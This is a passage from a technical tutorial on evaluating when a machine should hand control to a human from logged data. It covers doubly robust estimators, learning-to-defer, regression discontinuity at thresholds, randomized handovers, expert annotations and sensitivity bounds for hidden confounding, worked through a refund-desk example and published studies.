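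### Correcting the model with weights

Recorded outcomes can supply the same kind of correction without new trials if the evaluator weights them to represent the target rule. For a single step, *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the estimator as a prediction plus a weighted error:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\hat V(s_i) + w_i\big(Y_i - \hat Q(s_i, d_i)\big)\Big].$$

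The doubly robust estimator gives the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the outcome model is right. In the example of 1,000 easy and hard cases, the target rule gives every case to the human, and its true success rate is 77.5%. An outcome model that ignores difficulty predicts 67% for every case, and weights that ignore difficulty equal 2 for every case the human handled.

| Outcome model | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
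| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores difficulty | Correct | 67% | +10.5 points | 77.5% |
| Correct | Ignore difficulty | 77.5% | 0 | 77.5% |
| Ignores difficulty | Ignore difficulty | 67% | 0 | 67% |

In the first row, the human did 28 points better than predicted on 100 easy cases, each with a weight of 5, and 7 points worse on 400 hard cases, each with a weight of 1.25. Once weighted, these errors add up to the missing 10.5 points. In the second row, the predictions are right on average for each kind of case, so the errors cancel whatever the weights are. In the third row, the model and the weights lack the same label, so the correction can't fix the estimate.

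If $e(s)$ is the true probability that the human acts and $\hat e(s)$ the estimated one, the bias for the all-human rule is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{e(s)}{\hat e(s)}\right)\big(\hat Q(s,H) - Q(s,H)\big)\right].$$

Because the two errors multiply, small errors cause little bias. If the probabilities are 10% too high and the predictions are 10 points too high, the bias is about 1 point. But the estimator cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for taking over, because they distort both the probabilities and the predictions.

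*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the method to tasks with several steps:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\hat V_1(s_{i,1}) + \sum_t w_{i,1:t}\big(r_{i,t} + \hat V_{t+1}(s_{i,t+1}) - \hat Q_t(s_{i,t}, d_{i,t})\big)\Big].$$

Each term in the inner sum measures how much better or worse a step went than predicted. These terms carry the same cumulative weights as before, so a long task can still make the estimate very noisy. Voloshin and colleagues found that doubly robust methods could do worse than the outcome model alone when data were scarce and the environment was random, or when the logging probabilities had to be estimated. The methods helped consistently when the log was large or the recorded state left out something important. Even the most reliable method, which switches from the doubly robust estimate to the model's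 prediction partway through a task, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of conditions.

Some evaluators report several estimates. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) gives four for each treatment policy, using simulation, fitted evaluation, self-normalized weights and a doubly robust method. Disagreement among the four is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because they all rely on the same patient records.

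### One handover, now or one step later

The calculation is simpler if the machine can hand over control only once, permanently. Nie, Brunskill and Wager (2019), in *Learning When-to-Treat Policies*, study the medical version, in which a doctor decides at each visit whether to start a patient on a treatment that then continues. A patient still waiting for treatment corresponds to a task the machine still controls.

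Let $\mu_{\text{now}}(s_t)$ be the expected outcome if the human takes over at step $t$, and $\mu_{\text{next}}(s_t)$ the expected outcome if the machine takes this step and the human takes over at the next. Neither depends on the target rule, because no switching decisions remain after the handover. Suppose tasks succeed 80% of the time if the human takes over at step 1, 76% at step 2, 66% at step 3, and 60% if the machine finishes alone. Waiting one more step then costs 4, 10 and 6 points in turn. A rule that hands over at step 2 avoids the last two losses, so it gains 16 points over the machine alone. In general, if the rule would hand over at step $t_\pi$,

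$$V(\pi) - V(\text{machine alone}) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[\sum_{t=t_\pi}^{T} \big(\mu_{\text{now}}(s_t) - \mu_{\text{next}}(s_t)\big)\right],$$

where the average runs over tasks that the machine handles from start to finish.

Nie and colleagues estimate each difference by comparing tasks handed over at step $t$ with similar tasks handed over at step $t+1$ and applying a doubly robust correction. They fit the models on one part of the data and use them on another, so that no task helps to predict its own outcome. They also weight each task by the inverse of the probability that it would not yet have been handed over. The estimator does not correct errors in that weight, so, as they acknowledge, it is not doubly robust in the usual sense.

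The method also requires that a request for handover is never withdrawn. It does not cover a rule that calls for a clerk when a customer gets angry but cancels the request if the customer calms down before the clerk arrives. If a task can end before any handover, for example because the customer hangs up, the method needs an extension that estimates the chance of that.

In one simulation, the task was to decide when to stop a costly treatment over ten steps, using only a noisy measure of the patient's health. The researchers deliberately fitted models that ignored the history of this measure, so both the weights and the outcome models were wrong. Their method was still more accurate than weights alone. For evaluating one fixed rule, the standard doubly robust estimator did slightly better than their method, and both clearly did better than weights alone or fitted evaluation alone. Their method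 is more useful for comparing many handover rules, because it reuses the same estimated differences for all of them.

### Sequential Learning-to-Defer

Joshi and colleagues' method, Sequential Learning-to-Defer, allows control to return to the machine after each deferral. It takes a fixed machine policy and a log in which human experts made all the decisions. It learns from the log how the environment responds to actions, and uses this to predict the results of the machine's actions.

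At each step it compares deferring now with deferring one step later at the earliest. Let $V_H(s_t)$ and $V_M(s_t)$ be the expected outcomes if the human or the machine takes this step and the deferral rule picks the controllers after that. With a cost $c$ for deferring, the rule defers if

$$P\big(V_H(s_t) - c > V_M(s_t)\big) > \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold the user sets. Because both values include later deferrals, the rule can hand over before the machine does damage.

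The probability reflects uncertainty about the environment. Suppose the log shows an action four times in some state, and the patient improved three times. The best single estimate is 75%, but with no prior preference, plausible values range from about 28% to 95%. After 300 improvements in 400 cases, the range would be about 71% to 79%. Joshi and colleagues draw complete environments from such ranges, with separate dynamics for each time step because a patient's response to treatment may change. The algorithm works as follows:

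1. Estimate the range of plausible environments from the log, and start with a rule that never defers.
2. Draw 200 environments.
3. At the last step, calculate $V_H - c$ and $V_M$ for every state in each environment.
4. Set the deferral probability for a state to the share of environments in which $V_H - c$ is higher, and defer if it exceeds the threshold.
5. Move back one step and repeat, using the decisions already made for later steps.
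6. Go through the procedure again with resampled versions of the log to refine the probabilities.

For example, if the human does better in 130 of the 200 environments, the deferral probability is 0.65, so the rule defers at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.8.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on an artificial task, a diabetes simulator and two HIV treatment problems. The table gives average total rewards, with a margin of two standard errors:

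| Test | Deferral rule | Human alone | Machine alone | Steps deferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 8.03 ± 0.04 | 5.49 ± 0.04 | −1.80 ± 0.07 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 36.9 ± 0.2 | 34.2 ± 0.2 | 13.2 ± 0.2 | 40% |
| HIV, first study | 14.8 ± 0.3 | 14.1 ± 0.6 | 5.8 ± 0.2 | 34% |
| HIV, second study | 8.8 ± 0.1 | 5.6 ± 0.2 | 3.3 ± 0.3 | 46% |

These rewards leave out the cost of deferring, so they are not full policy values in the sense used here. The "human" is also a fixed policy in every test. In the diabetes simulator, it is a learned algorithm. In the first HIV study, the "human" is a second-line drug therapy based on medical guidelines, and the "machine" is a first-line therapy.

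The benefit of looking ahead is clearest in the synthetic task, which has eight states and 15 steps. One state carries a penalty of 5, and the machine tends to choose actions that lead towards it. The full method defers in the states before it, whereas a version that compares only immediate rewards does not account for the penalty until it reaches that state. That version's best result, 5.58, came from deferring at every step.

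### When the same data choose and score the rule

Joshi and colleagues measured rewards in the true environment for the synthetic task and the diabetes simulator. They could not do this for HIV, so they fitted an environment to the patient records by maximum likelihood and averaged the rewards over 1,000 simulated trajectories, as described in their appendix. The HIV figures of 14.8, 14.1 and 5.8 are therefore predictions from a learned model. They also chose the deferral rule using environments estimated from patient records and report no separate set of patients for scoring it.

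This favors the rule over the human alone, because the human policy was not selected using the results in the log. Suppose the human and the machine both succeed half the time in every state, and the log has ten cases of each per state. A rule that picks whichever did better in each state has a true success rate of 50%, but its estimated rate on the same records would be about 59%. Similarly, if a drug combination happened to do well in a few HIV patients, the rule could prefer it because of that luck, which would also raise the rule's score. Joshi and colleagues also report each method at its best-scoring settings. Even before accounting for these biases, the lead of 0.7 in the first HIV study is only about twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that the rule would beat the human on real patients.

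The margins of error are also too narrow, because they cover variation between simulated runs but not uncertainty about the fitted environment, which appears to be large. When Joshi and colleagues chose the rule using one random environment instead of 200, its value in the first HIV study fell from 14.8 to 9.3, well below the human alone. The synthetic and diabetes results barely changed. The HIV result suggests that environments compatible with the records differ enough that quite different rules work best in them. But it doesn't show that using 200 would help patients that much, because the scoring environment comes from the same records, and 200 draws together approximate it better than one does. Running all three policies in each plausible environment would show how often the rule does best.

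*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends cautious estimates where data are scarce. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead trains the simulator against a policy chosen to expose the simulator's largest errors. An evaluator should also choose the rule using one group of patients, then score it with a new model fitted to other patients. In Rhee's stroke study, the learning algorithms' own estimates of improvement were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate fitted evaluation.

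A separate evaluation can still be wrong. In Rhee's first evaluation, the estimated gain over the doctors was 0.0069 (p = 0.048), on a scale where one grade of disability counts for about 0.17. Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration to the reward raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then used models to predict the outcome and the penalty from each patient's condition on admission, and subtracted those predictions from the actual values. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). No treatment rule can affect a patient's condition on admission, so the subtraction should not change the true difference between two fixed rules. Rhee concludes that the earlier gains reflected good prognosis rather than good treatment. That is plausible, but Rhee also dropped the reward's separate terms for death and near-complete recovery and trained a new treatment rule on the new reward, so part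 of the fall may have come from those changes. A shop could run a cleaner version of this check by keeping the switching rule fixed and subtracting only what can be predicted from the customer's first message.

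## What can be done when the switching rule left nothing to chance?

Weights and outcome models both rely on similar steps that went to different controllers. Many systems produce no such steps, because their software scores how much each case needs a human and hands every case above a fixed threshold to a human. At the refund desk, for example, the software called a clerk whenever the machine's confidence was below 0.6. If the referral score is 1 minus the confidence, the clerk took every step with a score above 0.4 and the machine took the rest.

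### The jump at the threshold

A request with a score of 0.401 is hardly any harder than one with a score of 0.399, yet the clerk handles one and the machine handles the other. Regression discontinuity compares such near neighbors. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced it in 1960 to study whether public recognition helped students win scholarships. Palomba and colleagues apply it to deferral when the machine's answers on the deferred cases are missing. With $Z$ for the score and $c$ for the threshold, the effect of deferral at the threshold equals the jump in the average recorded outcome:

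$$\mathbb{E}[Y(H) - Y(M) \mid Z = c] = \lim_{z \downarrow c} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = z] - \lim_{z \uparrow c} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = z].$$

The equation holds if the average potential outcomes are continuous at $c$. The clerk's and the machine's success rates may both change with the score, but neither may jump at 0.4. If the shop also waived its return fee for every request above 0.4, the success rates could jump there, and the estimate would then include the effect of the waiver.

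To estimate the jump, an evaluator fits one line to the cases just below the threshold and another to those just above it, then compares them at the threshold. Suppose the machine's success rate falls from 76% at a score of 0.3 to 70% at 0.4, and the clerk's falls from 78% at 0.4 to 75% at 0.5. The jump at 0.4 is 8 percentage points. The averages on the two sides, 73% and 76.5%, differ by only 3.5 points because the clerk's cases are harder. Using a narrower range of scores makes it safer to assume straight lines but leaves fewer cases.

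Nobody can test continuity directly, because the log has no machine results above the threshold and no clerk results below it. Palomba and colleagues suggest indirect checks. Neither the number of cases nor anything fixed before the handover, such as the price of the kettle, should jump at the threshold. An evaluator can also look for jumps at false thresholds, where the controller did not change. The galaxy images failed several of these checks because most of their scores clustered around one value. Confidence scores from a language model would cause the same problem if they were all round numbers.

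### What the method found

Palomba and colleagues tried the method on the same seven deferring systems and five datasets. They knew both controllers' answers on the synthetic data, so the estimates there can be compared with the truth. The last column below gives the human's average lead over the machine on cases near each threshold, for the most accurate system. It is calculated from their published team accuracies.

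| Share of cases the machine handles | Estimated effect at the threshold | Human's actual lead nearby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −36 points | −34 points |
| 30% | −34 points | −27 points |
| 40% | −35 points | −8 points |
| 50% | +29 points | +24 points |
| 60% | +49 points | +39 points |

When the machine handles only 20% of cases, the system defers to the human even on cases the machine would handle better, so the effect at the threshold is negative. At 60%, the machine keeps cases the human would handle better. Every estimate has the right sign, but the one at 40% is far from the true effect. Its p-value of 0.05 implies a 95% interval from about −70 points to 0, even with 10,000 test cases.

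Most estimates on the real data were not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues suggest that the test sets may have been too small, since they had only about 880 to 5,000 cases and only cases near the threshold contribute much. They also note that team accuracy hardly changed with the threshold on some datasets, so the true effects there were probably small. The exceptions included a gain of 35 points for one system on the hate-speech data, when it deferred 10% of posts, and a few losses on the galaxy images, where the failed checks make the estimates doubtful.

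### Why the answer stays near the threshold

The shop can use the 8-point jump at the refund desk to decide which way to move its threshold. If a failed refund costs 20 euros, 8 points are worth 1.60 euros per request. The clerk's step costs 4 euros, so the shop should defer fewer of the requests with scores just above 0.4.

The slopes of the lines are a reasonable guide to raising the threshold to 0.42, but not to 0.8. In the example, the clerk's lead grows by 3 points for every 0.1 of score. If both lines continued straight, the lead would reach only 26 points at the highest score of 1. That is less than the 30 points needed to justify the clerk and two changes of control, so the shop would dismiss all its clerks. But the log contains no machine results above 0.4, and the machine might fail on nearly every request with a score of 0.9.

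### When the score moves during the task

An agent's software may recalculate the score at every step, and each handover can change later scores. Suppose two steps remain in a refund task, and each step the clerk takes raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. When the score is just above the threshold, the clerk takes the first step and often calms the customer, so the score is above the threshold again at the second step in only 20% of tasks. When the score is just below the threshold, the machine takes the first step, and the score is above the threshold at the second step in 60% of tasks. The success rate is then only 6 points higher for tasks that started just above the threshold, because the clerk more often takes the second step in the others.

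The 6 points correctly measure what handing over that one step achieves if the old threshold decides the next, but not what the clerk's step would achieve if the machine took the next step in both cases. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (Ruggieri, 2023) isolates that second kind of effect for school districts, where voters who narrowly reject a spending measure may approve another one later. The method adds the jump in the outcome after the first decision to the jump in the outcome's later change among districts that approved nothing the second time.

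This requires two assumptions besides continuity. First, the second decision must not affect the outcome already measured after the first. Second, if no district had approved again, average outcomes would have changed by the same amount in the districts that did approve again as in those that did not. This assumption, called common trends, is doubtful for shared control, because the rule calls the clerk when the score rises, which is when a task is getting worse. The method also needs an outcome after every step, and a refund has only one, at the end.

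A manager who wants to move the threshold needs a different quantity. Ghosh and Wager (2025), in *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs*, show that a log recorded under a single threshold determines the effect of moving it slightly for all steps. Lowering the threshold changes the policy value at the rate

$$-\frac{\partial V(\pi_c)}{\partial c} = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, f_t(c \mid \text{history})\; \delta_t^{\pi_c}(\text{history}, c)\,\big],$$

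where $f_t$ is the density of scores at the threshold and $\delta_t$ is the effect of deferring a step with exactly that score. This is the performance difference lemma for a very small change. The lemma requires effects that assume the new rule runs afterwards, which an old log usually lacks. But after a tiny shift the two rules are almost identical, so the effects under the old rule suffice. The log may even omit part of the state, because only the recorded score decided who acted.

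To estimate the gain per additional human step, the evaluator pools all steps with scores near the threshold and runs two regressions. One estimates the jump at the threshold in the total gain from that step to the end of the task, and the other estimates the jump in the number of human steps over the same period. In the refund example, the total gain jumps by 6 points. The number of human steps jumps by 0.6, because the clerk takes one more step now but 0.4 fewer later. Dividing 6 by 0.6 gives a gain of 10 points per additional clerk's step.

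Ghosh and Wager tested this in a simulation with 12 steps. A treatment at the threshold improved the next measurement by 1, but the gain over the whole period was about 4.3 per additional treatment. Ordinary regression discontinuity used only the next measurement, and its 95% intervals almost never contained 4.3. The new method's intervals contained it about 95% of the time, but with 500 simulated units their median width was 19, too wide to establish even the sign of the effect. With 64,000 units, the median width was 2. In a diabetes simulator, lowering the glucose threshold for insulin before meals had almost no effect on the next reading but a clear benefit over several days, which an evaluation of single steps would have missed.

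### Tossing a coin near the threshold

A shop that can change its software can avoid most of these difficulties. For scores between 0.3 and 0.5, it can choose at random who acts and record the probability. This creates overlap within the band and keeps hidden reasons from influencing the choice. The shop can then use the log to evaluate any threshold between 0.3 and 0.5, but not to learn how the machine does at 0.9 or what happens to waiting times when a new rule defers more requests.

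For long tasks, it is better to randomize once per task than at every step. If a coin decides every step in the band, a task that passes through the band five times has only a 1 in 32 chance of following a given threshold throughout. If the software randomly assigns each task a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 at the start, half of the tasks follow each rule to the end. The shop can then compare the two success rates directly, without weights, though it learns less about individual steps.

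The number of tasks needed depends mainly on the smallest difference $\Delta$ that the shop wants to detect. For success rates $p$ near 50%, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, each of the two groups needs

$$n = \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 7.85}{0.05^2} = 1{,}570 \text{ tasks}.$$

With a random draw, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 390 tasks per group, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9,800. Regression discontinuity needs about four times as many, or 6,280 on each side of the cutoff for a 5-point difference, if scores are spread evenly and outcomes change with score in a straight line on each side. It needs more because it compares the groups at the cutoff, which is at the edge of each group's scores.

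The comparison should include only tasks that enter the band. Both thresholds lead to the same decisions until a task enters it, so leaving out the other tasks causes no bias. If a fifth of all tasks enter the band, the shop needs about 15,700 refunds to get 3,140 that do. If it compared all tasks instead, a 5-point difference within the band would shrink to 1 point overall, and each group would need about 39,000 tasks.

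### When nobody may withhold the human

A random draw is wrong when one controller is clearly safer and a mistake could do serious harm. A shop should not randomly decide whether a clerk handles a customer's report that a kettle has burned a child, and a test driver must always be free to brake for a pedestrian. The law may also entitle someone to a human decision. The objection is weaker near the threshold, because a request with a score of 0.399 is already handled without a clerk, and the threshold may reflect how many clerks the shop employs rather than evidence about which controller does better.

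Unequal odds reduce the number of customers who lose the clerk. If the draw withholds the clerk from only 10% of tasks in the band, rather than half, about 870 customers lose the clerk instead of 1,570, but detecting a 5-point difference takes about 8,720 tasks instead of 3,140.

The shop can also randomize in one direction only, by sending a clerk some randomly chosen requests that the machine would normally handle. Nobody loses human help, although other customers may wait longer. The shop can then use the log to evaluate target rules that defer to clerks more often than the current rule, but not rules that defer less often.

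### Saving what the machine would have done

The shop can record the machine's proposal at every step the clerk takes, without carrying it out. This shadow decision comes from the model version in use at the time, so nobody has to restore an old model later. In single-step tasks with known answers, that is enough to calculate the effect of deferral on the deferred cases, but in longer tasks the log still doesn't show what would have happened after the machine's action.

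Shadow decisions can still put bounds on the effect of deferring a step. Suppose the machine proposed the same action as the clerk in 70% of her steps. If an action has the same consequences whoever takes it, and later steps would have had the same controllers, deferral changed nothing in those cases, so its average effect on success must lie between −30 and +30 percentage points. The clerk should not see the proposal before she decides, because it could change the human results the log is meant to record. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong AI predictions made clinicians less accurate.

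An outside evaluator may not have access to these proposals. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) consider a classifier that can decline to answer. They define its counterfactual score as its expected score if it had to answer every case, and estimate this with a doubly robust method. The test data must be independent of the training data, and every case must have some chance of receiving an answer. If the classifier always declines certain cases, it could be arbitrarily bad at them and the evaluator could not detect this from the data.

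In their simulation, two classifiers declined cases near their decision boundaries. They were 86% and 81% accurate on the cases they answered, but 86% and 74% accurate on all cases. With 2,000 cases and flexible prediction models, the doubly robust 95% intervals missed the true difference in 5% of runs, the expected rate. With linear models, the intervals missed it in every run, because those models couldn't fit a chance of declining that rose near the boundary and fell again on the other side.

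Choe and colleagues also compared two versions of one image classifier that used fixed thresholds to decide when to decline to classify an image. The method correctly found no difference between the versions, but the researchers attribute this to luck, since the two versions declined similar images and would have scored similarly on them.

Palomba and colleagues object that random abstention is impractical or unethical when a human takes the declined cases, because systems do not defer at random. The objection applies to letting the machine act at random, but Choe and colleagues also propose a milder option: regulators could require a vendor to reveal the machine's hidden answer in a small random share of the cases it declines, while the human still decides all of them. This would let an evaluator estimate the effect on the deferred for classification tasks, though for an agent it would again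 reveal only the next action.

### Asking people about steps they did not take

Clerks can also review a random sample of the steps that the machine handled and say what they would have done, which the log doesn't show. They should see what was on record at the time, but neither the machine's action nor the outcome. If they disagree with the machine on 20% of 1,000 sampled steps, the standard error of that rate is 1.3 percentage points. Their answers still don't show how the customer would have reacted, and a clerk reviewing in a quiet hour may decide better than one with six people waiting.

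An evaluator can also ask experts to predict how the task would have ended. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, by Tang and Wiens, calls these predictions counterfactual annotations. Simply adding them to the log as extra cases causes bias. Suppose half of all requests always succeed and half always fail, whoever handles them. A log with one request of each kind gives the correct success rate of 50%. If an expert correctly annotates only the successful request, the log then has two successes in three cases, and the estimate rises to 67%.

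Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each case's weight between the recorded outcome and its annotations. With two controllers, equal weights and an annotation at every step, the estimate works backwards through each task:

$$\hat v_t = \pi(d_t \mid s_t)\,\big(r_t + \hat v_{t+1}\big) + \pi(d'_t \mid s_t)\, g_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the part of the outcome that arises at step $t$, $d'_t$ is the controller that did not act, and $g_t$ is the expert's prediction of everything that would have followed if it had. For a deterministic target rule, the estimate follows the log until the first step where that rule would have chosen differently, then uses the expert's prediction for the rest. If the two rules agree 80% of the time at each step, the first disagreement comes at step 5 on average. Every task therefore contributes to the estimate, even one with 50 steps, but most of each result comes from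 an expert's opinion.

They tested the method on treatment policies in a sepsis simulator, using 50 datasets of 1,000 patients each. Outcomes ranged from −1 to 1. The last column shows how often each method correctly judged whether a new policy was better than the current one.

| Method | Error | Rank correlation with true values | Correct judgments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-decision weights, no annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
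| Annotations added as extra cases | 0.128 | 0.09 | 50.0% |
| New method, annotations assume the new policy | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| New method, annotations assume the current policy | 0.070 | 0.96 | 86.8% |
| As above, corrected with a fitted model | 0.028 | 0.98 | 90.1% |

Experts are more likely to predict what would follow under the practice they know, so the last two rows are more realistic than the third. Random errors in the annotations did little harm, even with a standard deviation of 1, because they largely averaged out. Missing annotations reduced accuracy, but filling them in using a model of the available ones helped. However, all the annotations came from the simulator rather than from people. The current policy also sometimes chose actions at random, so the log had some of the overlap that a fixed threshold removes.

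Errors that all experts share do not average out. Suppose the machine handled half of a set of single-step requests, and clerks overrate their own success by 10 points on every one of those. The estimate for an all-clerk rule is then 5 points too high. *CANDOR* (Mandyam and Tang, 2024) reports that inaccurate annotations can make an estimate worse than using none. It combines annotations with doubly robust estimators in three ways and tests these on several healthcare tasks, including real patient records. A doubly robust estimator can use recorded outcomes to correct an outcome model fitted to bad annotations, but only where there is overlap. Under a fixed threshold, there is no overlap in the cases the annotations cover, so the estimator cannot correct the model there.

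The evaluator can check the experts' annotations with a few random handovers. Suppose clerks predict that they would have succeeded on 85% of the machine's requests with scores between 0.3 and 0.4. The shop then sends a random sample of such requests to clerks, who succeed on 78%, so the evaluator can lower the annotations in that range by 7 percentage points. The shop has sent clerks no requests with scores below 0.3, so the evaluator can only guess the correction there.

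## What if the human knew something the log does not show?

A clerk who has just heard about a faulty batch of kettles knows something the machine does not, which is a good reason to give her the step. But if she also uses this knowledge to choose which steps to take, her results in the log partly reflect her choice of cases. This violates the condition that nothing outside the log influenced who acted. Random handovers would remove the bias, but many logs contain none, so the evaluator has to work out how wrong the estimate could be.

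### Salvageable and hopeless cases

Suppose 1,000 hard cases look identical in the log, but half are salvageable and half are hopeless. The human can often tell which are which, but nobody records that judgment.

| Type of case | Human takes | Human's success rate | Machine's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salvageable | 400 of 500 | 90% | 70% |
| Hopeless | 100 of 500 | 10% | 10% |

The clerk succeeds on 370 of her 500 cases (74%) and the machine on 110 of its 500 (22%), so the gap in the log is 52 percentage points. If each had handled all 1,000 cases, the clerk would have succeeded on 50% and the machine on 40%, so the true average effect is only 10 points. A failed case costs 20 euros, so the raw gap would imply that each case given to the clerk saves 10.40 euros. The true saving is 2 euros, which is less than the 4 euros her step costs.

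Weights, outcome models and longer logs can't correct this error, because nothing in the record separates the two types of case.

The human's knowledge is still valuable. Under the current arrangement, 48% of cases succeed. If the software gave her 500 cases at random instead, 45% would. If she took every salvageable case and no others, 50% would succeed, the same as if she handled everything, for half the work. A shop that takes away her choice in order to get cleaner data loses some of the benefit it is trying to measure.

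### A limit on what the human could have known

An evaluator can get a range of possible effects by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden information influenced who acted. The most common version is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. Let $e(s)$ be the probability that the human acts in recorded state $s$, and $e(s,u)$ the probability once we also know the hidden information $u$. The model assumes that

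$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e(s,u)\,/\,(1-e(s,u))}{e(s)\,/\,(1-e(s))} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

The hidden information can therefore multiply or divide the odds of a takeover by at most $\Lambda$. With $\Lambda = 1$, it has no influence. In the example, the human takes over in half of all cases, so the overall odds are 1. The odds are 4 for salvageable cases (80% to 20%) and 1/4 for hopeless ones, so $\Lambda$ is 4.

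By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the middle also equals the share of type $u$ among the human's cases divided by its share among the machine's. Salvageable cases make up 80% of the human's cases and 20% of the machine's, which again gives 4. This makes the bounds easy to calculate, because moving from one controller's cases to the other's can shrink the share of successes, or of failures, by at most a factor of 4.

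The machine succeeded on 22% of its own cases and failed on 78%. On the human's cases it would therefore have succeeded at least 5.5% of the time and failed at least 19.5% of the time, so its success rate there lies between 5.5% and 80.5%. Averaging with its own 22% gives 13.75% to 51.25% for all cases. The human succeeded on 74% of her cases and failed on 26%. On the machine's cases she would have succeeded between 18.5% and 93.5% of the time, which gives 46.25% to 83.75% overall. The effect of using the human instead of the machine then lies between

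$$46.25 - 51.25 = -5 \quad\text{and}\quad 83.75 - 13.75 = +70 \text{ points}.$$

The lower end is possible. Suppose both controllers would succeed on 46.25% of cases, only the machine on 5%, and neither on the rest. If the human takes 80% of the first group, 65% of the second and 20% of the third, the log again shows success rates of 74% for the human and 22% for the machine, although the human's success rate over all cases would be 5 points lower than the machine's.

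The range depends heavily on $\Lambda$:

| $\Lambda$ | Human on all cases | Machine on all cases | Effect in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74% | 22% | 52 |
| 2 | 61% to 80.5% | 16.5% to 33% | 28 to 64 |
| 3 | 49% to 83% | 15% to 44% | 5 to 68 |
| 4 | 46% to 84% | 14% to 51% | −5 to 70 |
| No limit | 37% to 87% | 11% to 61% | −24 to 76 |

With $\Lambda = 2$, the range leaves out the true effect of 10 points, so a bound based on too small a limit can mislead as badly as the raw gap. With no limit, the range for a yes-or-no outcome is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

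Real logs have many recorded states, and most methods apply the limit to the weights in each one. The usual weight, $\tilde W$, is one divided by the recorded probability of what happened. The true weight lies between $1 + (\tilde W - 1)/\Lambda$ and $1 + \Lambda(\tilde W - 1)$. In this example, the usual weight is 2 and the true weight lies between 1.25 and 5. Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, describe the next step as finding the lowest policy value that any allowed confounding could produce.

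In the example, each controller's weights must average 2 because its 500 cases must represent 1,000. An evaluator who ignores this and divides by the sum of the weights gets a wider range, −11 to +85 points instead of −5 to +70. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives formulas for sharp bounds, the narrowest that the data and the assumption allow, for tasks with a single decision.

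### Small allowances over many steps

The possible errors multiply over a long task. If $\Lambda$ is only 1.1 at each of 50 steps, the importance weight of a whole trajectory can be wrong by a factor of up to $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. The error approaches this limit only if the controller who acted was the unlikely one at every step. If both controllers were equally likely at every step, the limit is $1.05^{50}$, or about 11.

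*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which such errors make success appear to depend on who acts when it does not. In a version adapted to shared control, half of all tasks succeed and half fail, regardless of who handles them. The human takes each step with a probability of 51.2% in tasks that will succeed and 48.8% in tasks that will fail. The human is therefore about 11 times as likely to take all 50 steps in a task that will succeed as in one that will fail. Even an unlimited log would show a 92% success rate for tasks handled entirely by the human and 8% for those handled entirely by the machine.

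Their measure of confounding, $\Gamma$, is 1.1 in this example. It compares the odds for two hidden types with each other, whereas $\Lambda$ compares each type with the average. The example of salvageable and hopeless cases has a $\Lambda$ of 4 but a $\Gamma$ of 16, so an evaluator shouldn't use a value from a paper without checking how the paper defines the measure.

The bounds can remain useful if hidden information affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis care in which doctors first decide whether to give antibiotics, partly based on unrecorded conditions, and then follow standard protocols for up to four more steps. The data had a $\Gamma$ of 5. With their bounds, starting with antibiotics remained the better policy for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. With a cruder bound, which multiplies or divides each weighted outcome by $\Gamma$, that conclusion held only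 up to 1.75. The refund desk would resemble this case if a clerk chose which conversations to open and software made all later handovers.

Hidden information also does less harm when it is new at each step and unrelated to earlier steps, such as a brief fault on a customer's phone line. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the error then grows much more slowly. With $\Lambda = 1 + \varepsilon$ and $H$ steps worth up to 1 point each, the error of fitted Q-evaluation is at most proportional to $\varepsilon H^2$ for small $\varepsilon$. No method can remove this error completely, because two different processes can produce identical logs while their policy values differ by $2\varepsilon H$.

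To get a lower bound in this setting, the evaluator works backwards as in fitted evaluation but uses the worst allowed average at each step. Suppose the machine handles both steps of the refund conversations, and the log comes from clerks who chose which conversations to open rather than flipping a coin. With $\Lambda = 2$, the machine's success rate at the last step is at least 88% with calm customers and 24% with angry ones, compared with 90% and 40% in the log. The limit is looser for angry customers because the machine rarely handled them. At the first step, up to 62.5% of customers could become angry after the machine's opening, compared with 50% in the log. The lower bound is therefore $0.375 \times 88 + 0.625 \times 24 = 48\%$. The same calculation with the best allowed averages gives an upper bound of 81%, and the ordinary estimate is 65%.

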